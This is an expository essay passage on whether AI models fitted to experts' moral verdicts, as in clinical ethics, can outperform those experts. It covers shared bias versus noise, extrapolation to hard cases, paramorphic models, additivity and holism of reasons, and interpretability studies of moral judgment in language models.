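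A third model, trained on players rated up to 1,500, did not play better than they did. Zhang and colleagues found less variety in these players' moves. They suggest that a weak player resembles a stronger one who makes random mistakes, but that this stops being true at higher ratings. They add that a model's ability to remove errors is not evidence that it can find solutions beyond a human expert.

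In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) obtained an even larger gain with a model trained on the statements of 100 simulated experts. Each expert had 20% of the facts right, and the model answered over 80% of questions correctly. The experts' errors were independent by design. Abreu and colleagues point out that real people often share their misconceptions.

Demaree-Cotton and colleagues concede much of this. They say a program trained on the verdicts of many committees could smooth out the failings of each, and would probably be better than any single clinician or committee. A team at Duke University had made a similar claim about pooling the views of ordinary people, writing that this "may result in a morally better system than that of any individual human," as quoted in The Outline, an online magazine. Removing noise is not enough to support either claim, because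 a judge with less of the shared bias can still beat the average.

### An error of 10 points in every case

Suppose that many consultants read the file of the woman who refuses amputation. Each rates how strong the case is for operating against her will, from 0 to 100. Their ratings average 70, with a standard deviation of 15. Stipulate that the right answer is 60, though nobody at the hospital knows this. The mean squared error of a consultant is then

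$$(70-60)^2 + 15^2 = 100 + 225 = 325$$

A model that has learned the consultants' average gives 70, so its squared error is 100. Averaging removes the noise but leaves all of the shared bias. If the ratings follow a bell curve, about 41% of consultants still give a rating closer to 60 than the model's.

The hospital can work out part of this gain without knowing the right answer. If the right answer is $t$, a consultant's mean squared error is $(70-t)^2 + 225$ and the model's is $(70-t)^2$, so the model's is always 225 lower. But the ratings don't show how large the model's error is. Its squared error is 0 if $t$ is 70, 100 if $t$ is 60 and 900 if $t$ is 40.

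Even the difference of 225 assumes that the spread in ratings is noise. Suppose several patients have identical files, but consultants rate some of them 85 and others 55 because of something they noticed at the bedside. Part of the spread then reflects knowledge, which the model discards. The hospital has nothing like Goldberg's diagnoses to check this against. In the few studies that scored models of judges against another person's judgment, the models showed no reliable gain.

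A lower average error also does not guarantee better decisions, because the hospital has to turn the rating into a decision, and the result depends on where it sets the cutoff.

| Operate if the rating is above | Correct decision (right answer 60) | Consultants who decide wrongly | Model (rating 70) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Operate | 9% | Right |
| 65 | Do not operate | 63% | Wrong |
| 75 | Do not operate | 37% | Right |

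With the cutoff at 65, the consultants would wrongly operate on about 63 of 100 such patients, and following the model's rating would mean operating on all 100. If a patient asks for a second consultant, there is about a 60% chance that at least one of the two will advise against the operation, whereas the model gives the same answer every time.

Disagreement can also expose errors. When two consultants reach different verdicts on similar patients, a family may complain or a committee may investigate, and someone may discover what went wrong. An error that every verdict shares creates no disagreement to prompt such a check, and it affects the same kind of patient each time, in this case people whose refusal the profession takes too lightly.

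On the other hand, the consultants' scattered errors are also unfair, because whether a patient keeps her foot would depend on who was on duty. A uniform error is easier to repair. Subtracting 10 points from the model's ratings would correct every future verdict of this kind, whereas retraining dozens of consultants might not. But the hospital would first have to learn that the ratings were 10 points too high, and using the model removes some of the disagreements that might have led someone to find out.

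### From settled cases to hard ones

Demaree-Cotton and colleagues also object that METHAD was trained on rather obvious cases, while committees most need help with difficult, controversial ones. The trade-offs people accept in an easy moral case may not carry over to a hard one, whereas signs of lung cancer probably look much the same from one patient to the next.

Their easy example is an unconscious adult who needs painful emergency surgery that will very probably save their life. Almost everyone agrees that the long-term benefit outweighs the pain. Their hard example is Charlie Gard, a British baby whose parents and doctors disagreed in 2017 about an experimental treatment. The treatment would have meant about three months of painful intensive care for a tiny chance of an acceptable quality of life.

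Some invented numbers show why settled cases may not help. Take two rules:

- *Rule A:* treat if the expected years of good life exceed the time spent in pain.
- *Rule B:* do the same, but never impose months of pain on a child for less than a 5% chance of success.

Surgery with a 90% chance of 30 good years offers 27 expected good years for perhaps two weeks of pain, so both rules recommend it. If treatment instead gives a baby a 1% chance of 50 good years, or six expected months, and causes three months of pain, Rule A recommends it and Rule B forbids it. If the training data contain only cases like the surgery, both rules fit them perfectly. A model will still give an answer about the baby, but that answer will depend on how its developers built it and what it learned elsewhere, not on the committees' verdicts.

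METHAD's developers could correct its mistakes about competent refusals because they already knew the right answer. Developers could not correct a model this way on a case like Charlie Gard's, because there is no settled view of it.

Models can sometimes answer questions that none of the experts they learned from could. Abreu and colleagues describe how this might work with chains of facts. If one expert knows who founded a company and another knows where that person was born, a model trained on both might work out where the company's founder was born, which neither expert could do alone. This requires facts to combine in the same way in new questions as in old ones, but in ethics, people often disagree about how considerations combine.

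Removing noise from expert judgments also helps least on easy cases, where extrapolation is safest, because experts already agree on them. A model could remove more noise on hard cases like those in the kidney studies, but only if its developers had collected many verdicts on them.

METHAD's developers could reply that some hard cases have no right answer, or that several answers are acceptable. Demaree-Cotton and colleagues suggest this reply themselves, and think a program could then show which weights lead to treatment and which lead to stopping it. That would help parents and doctors see what they disagree about, but the developers would have to give up the claim that their program is more accurate than a committee.

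They also propose a different kind of training data, made up of very large numbers of ordinary people's judgments about short, simple cases that vary intentions, harms, consent, fairness and relationships. A program trained on these might handle a long clinical case better than people can, since people lose track when there are too many factors. The proposal would help with this overload, but it relies on generalizing from simple cases to complicated ones, a step that Demaree-Cotton and colleagues doubted in METHAD.

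### What the model should predict

Experts' current verdicts are one possible target for a model. Researchers have suggested others, and "beating the experts" means something different for each.

| Target | How a model could beat an expert | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Current consensus | By coming closer to the group's average or majority view than the expert's own verdict does | Ask more experts |
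| Verdicts after long reflection | By predicting where experts end up better than their first verdicts do | Have experts reflect at length on some test cases |
| Verdicts corrected for ignorance, confusion and partiality | By coming closer to what the expert would say without these defects | Partly, by supplying facts or removing distractions and seeing who changes their mind |
| The moral truth | By being right more often | No agreed method |

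Language models already predict the current consensus, meaning the average opinion, better than nearly everyone. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) used 555 Americans' ratings of how appropriate various actions are in various places, such as laughing at a job interview. Each scenario had about 40 ratings. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 came closer to the average ratings than any of the 555 people did. Three later models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each came closer than at least 96% of them.

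The contest was not quite equal, because the models had to estimate the average while the people gave their own opinions. Someone who thinks most Americans are too strict about phones on buses counts as inaccurate here, although they may know what other people think. Strimling and colleagues answer that a rating of appropriateness is largely a report of a shared norm. This is plausible for chewing gum in class but much less so for amputating a foot against the patient's will, where a consultant who dissents is claiming that the others are wrong.

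The models also made similar mistakes. GPT-4.5 rated reading in church at 2.7 out of 9. People rated it at 6.4, perhaps because they thought of hymns and prayer books. Two of the other three models also rated it well below the human average. Across all scenarios, the correlation between any two models' errors was between .29 and .60. A hospital that asked another company's model for a second opinion might therefore get the same mistake.

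Fitting a model to the verdicts experts reach after long reflection could remove some shared bias, if experts would notice the bias given more time. Medicine offers some support. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) had three retina specialists grade photographs for diabetic eye disease, first alone and then by discussing every disagreement until they reached a consensus. Alone, each specialist had found 74–82% of the cases that the consensus classed as moderate or worse. A majority vote found 88%, and the remaining 12% emerged only in discussion.

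When the team scored its model against the majority vote, sharper images seemed to help only slightly in detecting mild or worse disease. Against the better standard, the consensus, the same change raised a standard accuracy measure from .952 to .984 (1 is perfect). Errors in the answer key can hide a real improvement, because the model is marked down for correct answers that the key has wrong.

Krause and colleagues trained their model on 1.6 million photographs with ordinary grades and used only 3,737 with consensus grades, to choose its settings. A hospital could similarly collect many quick verdicts and a few carefully considered ones. But the retina specialists were looking for physical signs in the same photograph, and they spent much of their discussion defining the grades more precisely. Norwegian ethics committees that discussed the same case at length still reached different conclusions,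 so moral reflection may not lead everyone to agree.

Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, tried to predict slow judgments from fast ones. They collected about 25,000 judgments from more than 800 people on two tasks. In one, participants judged whether statements by American politicians were true, and could look things up. In the other, they compared quantities without looking them up, for example judging whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms. For each comparison, participants gave a probability after 15 seconds, and could revise it after another minute and again after three more. The political task allowed up to eight minutes.

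Evans and colleagues hid nearly all the slow judgments from the programs during training, to imitate a situation in which they are scarce. On the comparisons of quantities, always guessing 50% gave a mean squared error of .138. The best program's error was .112 when it trained on only 3% of the slow judgments, and .098 when it trained on all of them. Fast judgments therefore helped, but the team considers its dataset a poor test. People's slow answers differed less from their fast ones than the team had hoped, and differences between people were hard to tell from noise. The most successful programs also relied on other people's answers to the same question, so they could not handle a question nobody had answered. Language models have improved greatly since 2018, which should make that last problem easier, but slow judgments are still expensive to collect.

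The team also tested a "clairvoyant" program that always predicted that people would give the correct answer with complete confidence. Its error was .216, far worse than guessing 50%. Knowing the truth is a different skill from knowing what people will conclude after thinking, at least when they think for only a few minutes. A model that predicts reflective verdicts well may therefore still give inaccurate answers.

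Evans and colleagues stress that their method does not need questions with objective answers. The target could equally be a researcher's considered opinion of a new paper or an ethicist's considered verdict. But an ethics consultant's week of reflection differs from four minutes spent estimating the weight of a whale, and no experiment has shown that quick moral verdicts predict the results of such reflection.

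Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021), in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, want a model to predict what people would say if they were informed, rational and impartial. They give the example of a transplant surgeon who told them about being woken at 3 a.m. to choose which patient would get a kidney. The surgeon was groggy, had only minutes to decide and no time to read the charts, and presumably liked some patients more than others.

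Their proposal begins with surveys that ask the public, doctors and hospital administrators which features of a patient should and should not affect the choice. People then choose between patients, much as in the kidney studies, and a program learns each person's pattern of choices. The corrections come next:

- *Ignorance.* Researchers give some participants more information than others and measure how the verdicts change. The model can then estimate what uninformed people would say if they knew more. The idea comes from the US Supreme Court justice Thurgood Marshall, who argued that Americans would reject the death penalty if they were better informed about it.
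- *Confusion.* Researchers describe each patient with three, six or nine features. If someone gives a feature great weight only when there are many others to consider, that weight may be a sign of overload.
- *Partiality.* The survey leaves out features such as race, religion and wealth. Researchers also check whether other information, such as a postcode, brings them back indirectly.

The surgeon would still make the decision. If the corrected model of her own judgments agreed with her, she could be more confident, and if it disagreed, she would have a reason to stop and think or ask a colleague.

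This could remove some shared bias as well as noise. Suppose the consultants in the amputation case rate the patient 10 points too high because they all believe that people who refuse life-saving surgery are usually confused. If that belief is false, evidence about such patients should lower the ratings, and the model could learn by how much. But if the consultants know all the facts and give too little weight to a person's right to refuse, more evidence will not correct their ratings.

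Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg admit that they have not tested all of these methods and that confusion is hard to distinguish from a sensible response to context. For example, a patient's five children may count in her favor until we learn from the ninth feature that she was convicted of abusing them. The researchers who build the model have to decide which changes of mind are corrections, and to do so they must rely on their own moral views or those of a majority.

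### If there are moral facts, and if there are not

Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. For a realist, it could be a fact that the right answer in the amputation example is 60, and even the considered verdict of every expert would only be evidence about that fact. A model that perfectly predicted those verdicts could still be wrong by 10 points. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg treat the judgment of an ideal observer as evidence of what is right, and do not claim that it makes anything right.

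Anti-realists deny that such independent facts exist. On one view often counted as anti-realist, the right answer is whatever people would endorse under ideal conditions. A perfect model of corrected verdicts would then be right by definition, as in the content moderation example. The remaining disputes would be about which conditions are ideal, and whose verdicts count if people would still disagree under them.

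Other anti-realists think that moral verdicts express attitudes and that no answer is correct for everyone. On this view, the number 60 has no meaning apart from someone's standards, and the calculation that gave 325 and 100 cannot show that the model is closer to the truth. The model can still be closer to what the consultants themselves would say under better conditions. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg note that many anti-realists agree that moral judgments should not rest on ignorance, inattention or bias. Realists and many anti-realists can therefore accept a model that uses the surgeon's own standards to correct her judgment at 3 a.m. They disagree about whether a profession that follows its own standards perfectly could still be mistaken.

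### Philosophy by AI without an answer key

More ambitious proposals would have AI work out moral questions itself instead of predicting anyone's verdicts. The pseudonymous author Bentham's Bulldog defends this idea in *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest post for the research organization Forethought. The author gives about 60% odds that people could in principle build AIs that discover the right answers to important moral questions. Even if they cannot, the author thinks AIs would probably come closer to the answers than humans do.

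One argument that a model could beat the experts is that people already know things they cannot verify, such as that stars still exist after they leave the observable universe. Evolution produced a general ability to reason that turned out to be useful in philosophy, even though it did not select for philosophical knowledge, and training an AI to be highly intelligent might have the same effect. Bentham's Bulldog adds that the task would be easier if moral truth depended on human attitudes, because one can check what people would care about under given conditions.

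The post describes two plans for training such AIs. In the first, human philosophers grade AIs on the quality of their reasoning, not on whether the graders agree with the conclusions. The best AIs then grade the next generation, and so on. This relies on the fact that good philosophy is easier to recognize than to produce. In the second plan, which comes from the researcher Carl Shulman, developers would build several AIs that form beliefs in different ways, for example by giving more or less weight to intuition or to simplicity. They would find out which AI does best on questions with checkable answers, such as those in mathematics and forecasting, and then ask that one about ethics.

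Bentham's Bulldog also gives reasons why these plans could fail. Careful reasoning may only make beliefs consistent with one another, so an AI that starts from mistaken intuitions could end up consistently wrong. An ideal Kantian and an ideal utilitarian might reason equally well and never agree, in which case grading their reasoning would not show who was right. And the methods that work best in forecasting may not work best in ethics. Shulman's plan thus faces the difficulty that Demaree-Cotton and colleagues raised about METHAD, except that it needs a way of reasoning, rather than a set of weights, to carry over from one kind of question to another.

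The post's main safeguard is to trust answers that different AIs, or different methods, agree on. One reason for caution is that Strimling and colleagues found that models from competing companies misjudged the same situations in the same direction. If AIs learn their first intuitions from much the same human writing, they may agree because they share a bias, as the consultants do in the amputation case. Agreement between AIs that started from very different intuitions would be much better evidence. But their developers could not tell from a good record in mathematics and forecasting which intuitions about a patient's right to refuse surgery are worth starting from.

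## Whether a model that matches the verdicts has the experts' reasons

Two consultants may both advise against amputation, one because the patient refuses and the other because he expects the operation to fail. The considerations that produce a verdict are its *operative reasons*. A *stated reason* is the one someone gives when asked, which may differ from the operative one. A model fitted only to verdicts is given neither, so even if it matches the consultants' verdicts almost every time, it may do so for different reasons.

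### One set of verdicts, several formulas

In *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, Hoffman (1960) borrowed a word from mineralogy for this gap. Calcite and aragonite have the same chemical formula, that of calcium carbonate, but optical tests show that their crystals differ in structure. Mineralogists call calcite that has formed from aragonite a paramorph. Hoffman, a psychologist, called a formula that predicts a clinician's judgments a *paramorphic representation*. Like the chemical formula, it explains a good deal but does not establish the underlying structure.

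Hoffman illustrated the point with two equations. Suppose a clinician's ratings always equal $X+Y$, the sum of two positive test scores. They then also equal $\sqrt{X^2+2XY+Y^2}$, which gives the same number in more steps. No set of ratings could show which calculation the clinician performs. This did not trouble Hoffman, because he thought a scientific model only has to predict well and lead to further testable results.

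Two formulas that are equal everywhere will at least treat every future patient alike. Formulas that merely agree on the cases a hospital has collected may not. Suppose the hospital has 100 proposed treatments on file, and the consultant permitted a treatment exactly when the patient consented. The model looks only at whether the treatment would do the patient more harm than good. In 95 of the cases, the two features point the same way:

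| | Patient consents | Patient does not consent |
|---|---|---|
| More good than harm | 47 | 3 |
| More harm than good | 2 | 48 |

The model matches 95 of the 100 verdicts and gets the other five wrong. If the hospital tested it on 20 of these cases chosen at random, there would be a 32% chance that the sample included none of the five. The model would then score 100%, and the hospital would miss the problem.

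On days when the woman with gangrene understands her situation, she belongs with the three patients in the top right cell. The operation would save her life and she refuses it, so the consultant would forbid it and the model would allow it. If benefit and consent conflicted for 40 of the next 100 patients, agreement would fall from 95% to 60%. METHAD's error about competent refusals had a similar cause, since few of its training cases combined a refusal with a large benefit.

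A regression that includes both features can find evidence of the consultant's reason in the five cases, but the result depends heavily on those five verdicts. With consent, net benefit and the verdict each coded as +1 or −1, the fitted weights are 1 for consent and 0 for benefit if the consultant makes no slips. One slip among the five changes them to about 0.8 and 0.2, and two slips to about 0.6 and 0.4. The other 95 verdicts cannot correct this, because consent and benefit match in all of those cases. A consultant who slips on 8% of files has a 34% chance of at least one slip among the five.

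Dawes's randomly weighted formulas predicted well partly for the same reason: when cues go together, very different weights give similar answers.

Even a model that tracked consent might lack the consultant's reason for caring about it. She may think that people have a right to decide what happens to their bodies, or that forced treatment frightens other patients away from hospitals. These reasons lead to different verdicts only in unusual cases, such as a forced treatment that nobody else would hear about, and the hospital's files are unlikely to contain such a case.

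### Reasons that do not add up

A weighted sum can also have the wrong form, whatever its weights. Many philosophers have thought of moral reasons as weights on a pair of scales, and Keeling (2021) states this view precisely in *A dilemma for reasons additivity*. On this view, each relevant factor has a fixed weight for or against an act, regardless of which other factors are present, and the act is permissible if the weights in favor exceed the weights against.

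The view supports a common method in ethics. A philosopher describes two cases that differ in a single factor, finds that the verdicts differ, and concludes that the factor matters in other cases too. Kagan (1988) objected in *The additive fallacy* that such arguments assume that factors make separate contributions which add up. For example, suppose two conscious adults need the same operation, and one agrees to it while the other refuses. Comparing them shows that consent matters in their cases, but not that lack of consent counts as heavily against operating on an unconscious accident victim, who can neither agree nor refuse.

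In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, the philosopher Jonathan Dancy defends *holism* about reasons, the view that a feature can count in favor of one act, against another, and not at all in a third case. If something looks red, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But if you know that a drug has swapped red and blue in your vision, the same appearance is a reason to believe it is blue. Likewise, the fact that an act is illegal usually counts against it, but can count in its favor if the act protests a law that intrudes on private life.

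Here is a reversal of this kind from medicine:

| | Patient has asked to know her diagnosis | Patient has asked not to know |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor tells her | Right | Wrong |
| Doctor does not tell her | Wrong | Right |

No weighted sum of these two features gives all four verdicts. Let $t$ be +1 if the doctor tells her and −1 if not, and let $k$ be +1 if she has asked to know and −1 if she has asked not to. Suppose a score $b + w_1t + w_2k$ is positive when the act is right and negative when it is wrong. The two right cells require

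$$b + w_1 + w_2 > 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad b - w_1 - w_2 > 0$$

Adding these gives $2b > 0$. The two wrong cells require

$$b + w_1 - w_2 < 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad b - w_1 + w_2 < 0$$

Adding these gives $2b < 0$, which is a contradiction. Keeling proves the same result for a bomb that explodes only if exactly one of two villains reaches a switch.

Defenders of adding can reply that the table lists the wrong features. On their view, the relevant feature is whether the doctor does what the patient asked, which counts in the same direction in all four cells. Keeling thinks this sort of reply is reasonable for cases like the bomb, where the real reason to panic is the explosion, not which villain got past the guards. A statistician can make the same fix by adding the product $t \times k$ as a cue, much as a separate cue for full autonomy lets a weighted sum reproduce MedEthEx's answers. But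 the statistician has to know which product to add, because twenty cues make 190 pairs, far too many to estimate from a set of cases the size of METHAD's.

Keeling's main argument concerns simpler combinations. Suppose doctors may give a treatment if the patient consents *or* a court authorizes it, but may take a kidney from a living donor only if the donor consents *and* is healthy enough. Count each factor as +1 if present and −1 if absent. When only one of the two factors is present, the total is either $w_1 - w_2$ or $w_2 - w_1$. Each total is the negative of the other, so a rule that treats them alike must have them both at zero. A total of zero must then mean yes for the treatment but no for the kidney. A regression can avoid this problem by adding a constant that moves the cutoff, but it needs a different constant for each kind of decision.

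Some holists deny that anyone can state in finite terms either when a feature becomes a reason or how reasons combine. Berker (2007) argues that holding both views leaves them without a coherent notion of a reason. Dancy compares moral experience to knowing the word "and", whose many different uses a competent speaker can handle without a rule that covers them all. If he is right, no finite list of extra cues would describe everything a good consultant knows, though a model might still predict most of her verdicts.

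A weighted sum's predictive accuracy is poor evidence in this dispute, because a simple sum predicted very well even in the ellipse task, where the true rule was multiplication.

### What a neural network can and cannot fix

A neural network can fit the diagnosis table without anyone recoding it. Two internal units are enough:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\, t+k) \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\, -t-k) \qquad \text{score} = h_1 + h_2 - 1$$

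When the doctor does as the patient asked, one unit equals 2 and the other equals 0, so the score is 1. When the doctor does the opposite, both units equal 0 and the score is −1. Training can find weights like these from examples, and larger networks can represent far more complicated patterns.

This flexibility does not help with the 100 treatments. A network that receives both features could learn to rely on consent, or it could learn to permit every beneficial treatment and memorize the five exceptions. In the second case it would match all 100 verdicts but still permit a beneficial operation on the next competent patient who refuses. More flexible models can fit more verdicts, but they can also fit them in more ways, so a perfect match is even weaker evidence that the model has the experts' reasons. Extra cases help only if benefit and consent conflict in some of them.

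### Whether experts know their own reasons

The hospital could ask the consultant for her reasons and check the model against them, but this works only if she knows them. Hoffman tested something close to this by having judges divide 100 points among the cues according to how much each had influenced them. He compared the points with weights from a regression. Because ordinary regression weights are hard to compare between judges, he converted them into shares that sum to 1:

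$$w_i = \frac{\beta_i\, r_i}{R^2}$$

Here $\beta_i$ is the regression weight of cue $i$ on a common scale, $r_i$ is the cue's correlation with the judgments, and $R$ is the correlation between the judgments and the formula's predictions.

Two of his judges rated the intelligence of 100 people from nine pieces of information. The formula's predictions correlated at .95 with Judge 15's ratings and .83 with Judge 18's. Judge 18's points agreed closely with the fitted shares, but Judge 15's differed considerably on three of the nine pieces of information. Judge 15 therefore described his ratings less accurately, even though the formula predicted them better.

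Another judge, whom Hoffman calls Psychologist D, rated how sociable people were from eight personality scores and described the method at length. D looked for patterns, considered some scores in pairs and ignored values near the average. Hoffman turned this account into a formula that included two products of scores and put extra emphasis on extreme values. Its predictions correlated with D's ratings at .88, while those of a plain weighted sum correlated at .91. D had also given both products more importance than their fitted weights indicated. Hoffman suggested that people may like to think they are more complex than they are, though he admitted that one psychologist is a small sample. The better fit of the sum also does not prove that D was adding, by Hoffman's own argument about paramorphic formulas.

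Moral judgments show a similar gap. In the repeated kidney choices, the people with the most stable answers gave accounts of their own weights that differed most from the fitted ones. *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment* (Cushman, Young and Hauser, 2006) examined this gap with pairs of stories that differed in one respect. In one story, Evan pulls a lever that drops a man in front of a runaway boxcar, so that his body slows it and saves five people. In the other, Dennis pulls a lever that diverts the boxcar away from the five and, as a side effect, drops a man onto the other track. On average, people judged Evan's act worse.

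The 332 participants, recruited online, rated such stories on a seven-point scale from "forbidden" to "obligatory". The researchers then showed participants pairs of stories they had judged differently and asked them why. An explanation counted as adequate if it named any difference between the stories that could account for the person's answers.

| Principle behind the judgments | Adequate explanation | Unsure how to explain | Denied any moral difference |
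|---|---|---|---|
| Harm by acting is worse than harm by failing to act | 81% | 5% | 2% |
| Harm by touching the victim is worse than harm without contact | 60% | 4% | 13% |
| Harm as a means is worse than harm as a side effect | 32% | 22% | 17% |

People judged in line with all three principles but could seldom explain the last one. Some said they had clicked the wrong button, and others relied on facts that were not in the story. Such explanations were more common for the difference between means and side effects (29%) than for the difference between acting and failing to act (10%). Cushman and colleagues think people made some of them up on the spot. In *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007) reported a similar gap between judgments and explanations in a large set of online answers to dilemmas about means and side effects.

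An adequate explanation does not prove that a principle produced the verdict, since people may think of the principle only when someone asks. Most participants had no training in moral philosophy, but an ethics consultant has probably studied the difference between means and side effects and could cite it at once. Citing it would show that she knows the principle, but not that it produced her verdict.

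In 2000, Jonathan Haidt and colleagues made the stronger claim that moral verdicts come from quick feelings, with reasons added later. They told people about an adult brother and sister who sleep together once, use two kinds of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. At first, 20% of participants said this was acceptable. An interviewer then rebutted each objection by pointing out that nobody was harmed. By the end, 32% found it acceptable, and many of the others insisted it was wrong while admitting they couldn't say why. They called this *moral dumbfounding* and took it as evidence for their claim.

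In *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) argue that these people did have reasons, but that the interviewer had ruled them out. Most participants in their own study did not believe the story's claim that the relationship would survive unharmed. Others may have thought that incest is wrong in itself or shows bad character, whether or not it causes harm. Someone who has just heard that harm is not an acceptable answer may stop explaining out of politeness. When Royzman and colleagues took participants' actual beliefs into account, their estimate of dumbfounding fell to about zero.

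Other researchers still find some moral dumbfounding. In *Searching for moral dumbfounding*, McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2017) counted only people who admitted to having no reason, and found it in 20% of a college sample and 16% of an online sample. The figures rose to 32% and 24% when they included people who simply declared in writing that the act was wrong. In *Reasons or Rationalisations*, McHugh, McGann and colleagues later examined whether the principles people endorse in these studies guide their judgments or justify them afterwards.

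The size of the effect therefore depends a good deal on how researchers define it. The dispute also matters for interviews with consultants. A consultant who says that an operation is "just wrong" may have no reason, or she may have one that the interviewer's questions don't let her give.

### Twenty people explain their choices about kidneys

*Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of what people say while making such choices. The researchers interviewed 20 Americans from the general public, not doctors or ethicists. Participants said which features of a patient should matter, then chose between two patients three times and explained each choice. The second and third comparisons were the same for everyone. The researchers took them from the earlier kidney study because many people in that study had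 changed their answers to them. Participants split 14 to 6 on one and 12 to 8 on the other.

People who agreed that a feature mattered often disagreed about why. Some gave priority to patients who had waited a long time because those patients needed a kidney urgently, some because the patients had suffered longer on dialysis, and some because it was the patients' turn. A formula would give waiting time a positive weight for all three groups. Yet the groups might disagree about a patient who has waited seven years but is in stable health.

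Half of the participants used cutoffs or otherwise transformed a feature. One said that losing a parent is so terrible for a child that having one child or two should make no difference. For this person, patients with no, one and two children have the values 0, 1 and 1. If the three kinds of patient are equally common, the best straight line through these values is

$$\text{value} = 0.17 + 0.5 \times \text{children}$$

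The line appears to fit the participant's values well, with a correlation of .87, but it gives a patient with two children a half-point advantage over a patient with one, which the participant rejected.

Some participants counted children only if the children, or the patient, were young. Others ignored small differences between patients, such as two years on the waiting list. When a choice was hard, some decided by the one feature they cared about most, while others gave each patient points. Most said that assigning weights described their approach well, but they could say only which features mattered more, not by how much.

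Four of the 20 changed their minds about a feature as they talked. One had said that the hours a patient could work should not matter, then began to use them as a sign of the patient's quality of life. Six were unsure of their decisions, and some of them said that more information might change the answer.

Keswani and colleagues conclude that every common type of model leaves something out. Weighted sums miss the cutoffs and the features whose importance depends on other features. Rule lists can include both, but would need a great many rules, and different ones for each person. Neural networks can represent the patterns, but people cannot easily see how, and an explanation produced afterwards may not describe what the network did. The participants also reconsidered their views in conversation, which none of these models does.

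This evidence consists of stated reasons, so the doubts about Psychologist D apply here too. The participants may have described rules that they did not follow, and the researchers noticed that many participants confused their own strategy with the policy they would recommend to a hospital. A better test would build each person's cutoffs into a formula and check whether it predicted that person's later choices better than a plain sum did, but three choices per person are too few for that.

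### Looking inside the networks

Researchers can inspect a network's calculations, so they can look directly for the reasons that produce its verdicts. They have located parts of language models that affect answers to moral questions, and some have called these parts moral. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, November 2026) tested whether that label is right. A part that changes how a model completes "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" might respond to moral content, to judgments of any kind, or just to the word "morally".

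The researchers wrote pairs of short phrases, each with a better and a worse version. Five people who did not know the purpose of the study rated the pairs, and 227 passed. In 80 of these the difference was moral, such as comforting versus mocking a crying child. In 107 it involved some other standard, such as manners (greeting versus avoiding the host of a party), prudence, taste or evidence. The other 40 described good or bad things that did not involve judging anyone's conduct. They tested 14 openly available models with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

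They concentrated on *attention heads*, components that carry information from earlier words to later ones. The method works in four steps:

1. Run the model on the worse phrase and record how strongly it prefers words such as "acceptable" to words such as "wrong".
2. Run it again on the same phrase, but replace the output of one head with that head's output for the better phrase.
3. Measure how far the answer moves. This is the head's effect.
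4. Repeat for every head, and divide each effect by the total for that pair.

Ten heads in each model had appeared to be moral when tested on an earlier set of moral phrases. On the new pairs, these heads accounted for about the same share of the total effect whether the standard was moral or not. The ratio of the two shares was 1.00 with the word "morally" in the prompt (97.5% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.07) and 0.90 without it (0.84 to 0.96). When the prompt included "morally", disabling the ten heads removed about 23% of the models' preference for the better phrase on moral pairs and 28% on pairs with other standards.

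The heads also mattered for sentences the team had not written. On 400 everyday scenarios from a public ethics test, disabling them removed 37–39% of the difference the models showed between acceptable and unacceptable conduct, while disabling ten heads chosen at random removed 1–3%. The models therefore seem to use much of the same mechanism to judge a theft and a rude remark.

In one small model, 442 of the 512 heads had a significantly larger effect on moral phrases than on neutral ones. Without the comparison with other standards, readers could have concluded that most of the model was devoted to morality. Liga and colleagues also examined *features*, recurring patterns that a second program extracts from a model's activity. The supposedly moral features mostly responded to the word "morally". In the same model, their average activity was 0.150 on moral phrases that ended in "morally"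 and 0.007 when "typically" replaced it. On neutral phrases, adding "morally" raised their average activity from 0.001 to 0.096.

The models still distinguished between kinds of standard. When prompted to complete "is a matter of", they chose the same standard as the human raters 81–92% of the time. Disrupting the internal signal for moral words weakened moral verdicts by 2–11% in seven of the eight models where this was tried, and weakened other verdicts less or not at all. The models therefore contain information about morality that has a small effect on their verdicts, but most of the processing the researchers could trace is common to every kind of evaluation.

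None of this shows that the models lack moral reasons. Psychologists have long disagreed about whether people have a separate capacity for moral judgment or use a general capacity to evaluate conduct, so people, like the models, may use shared machinery. The study also used small models and short phrases, and it is not yet clear exactly what a head computes.

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, looked for distinctions within morality. The study trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect six kinds of moral concern, including care, fairness and authority, in the internal activity of three models. Each kind had its own pattern, though the patterns overlapped. Other probes detected conflicts between two concerns, such as care and authority when a nurse breaks the rules to give a dying patient an unapproved painkiller. The pattern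 for that kind of conflict partly resembled a combination of the care and authority patterns, but most of it did not.

This might mean that the models represent a conflict as more than the sum of its parts, as Kagan's argument suggests they should. It might also be partly noise, because there were only 20 examples of each type of conflict, and each pattern in the smallest model had 2,048 numbers.

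A probe can also detect information that the model hardly uses. Liga and colleagues identified the standard behind a phrase 83% of the time from the output of their ten heads. They did equally well with ten heads chosen at random, which contributed far less to the verdict. If a probe found "the patient refuses" inside the hospital's network, the network might still be deciding by medical benefit. It would be more informative to replace the internal activity for a refusal with the activity for an agreement. If the network relies on consent, the verdict should change. But that change would not show whether the network treats refusal as a patient's right or only as a phrase that usually comes before "not permissible".

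## Training on the experts' reasons as well as their verdicts

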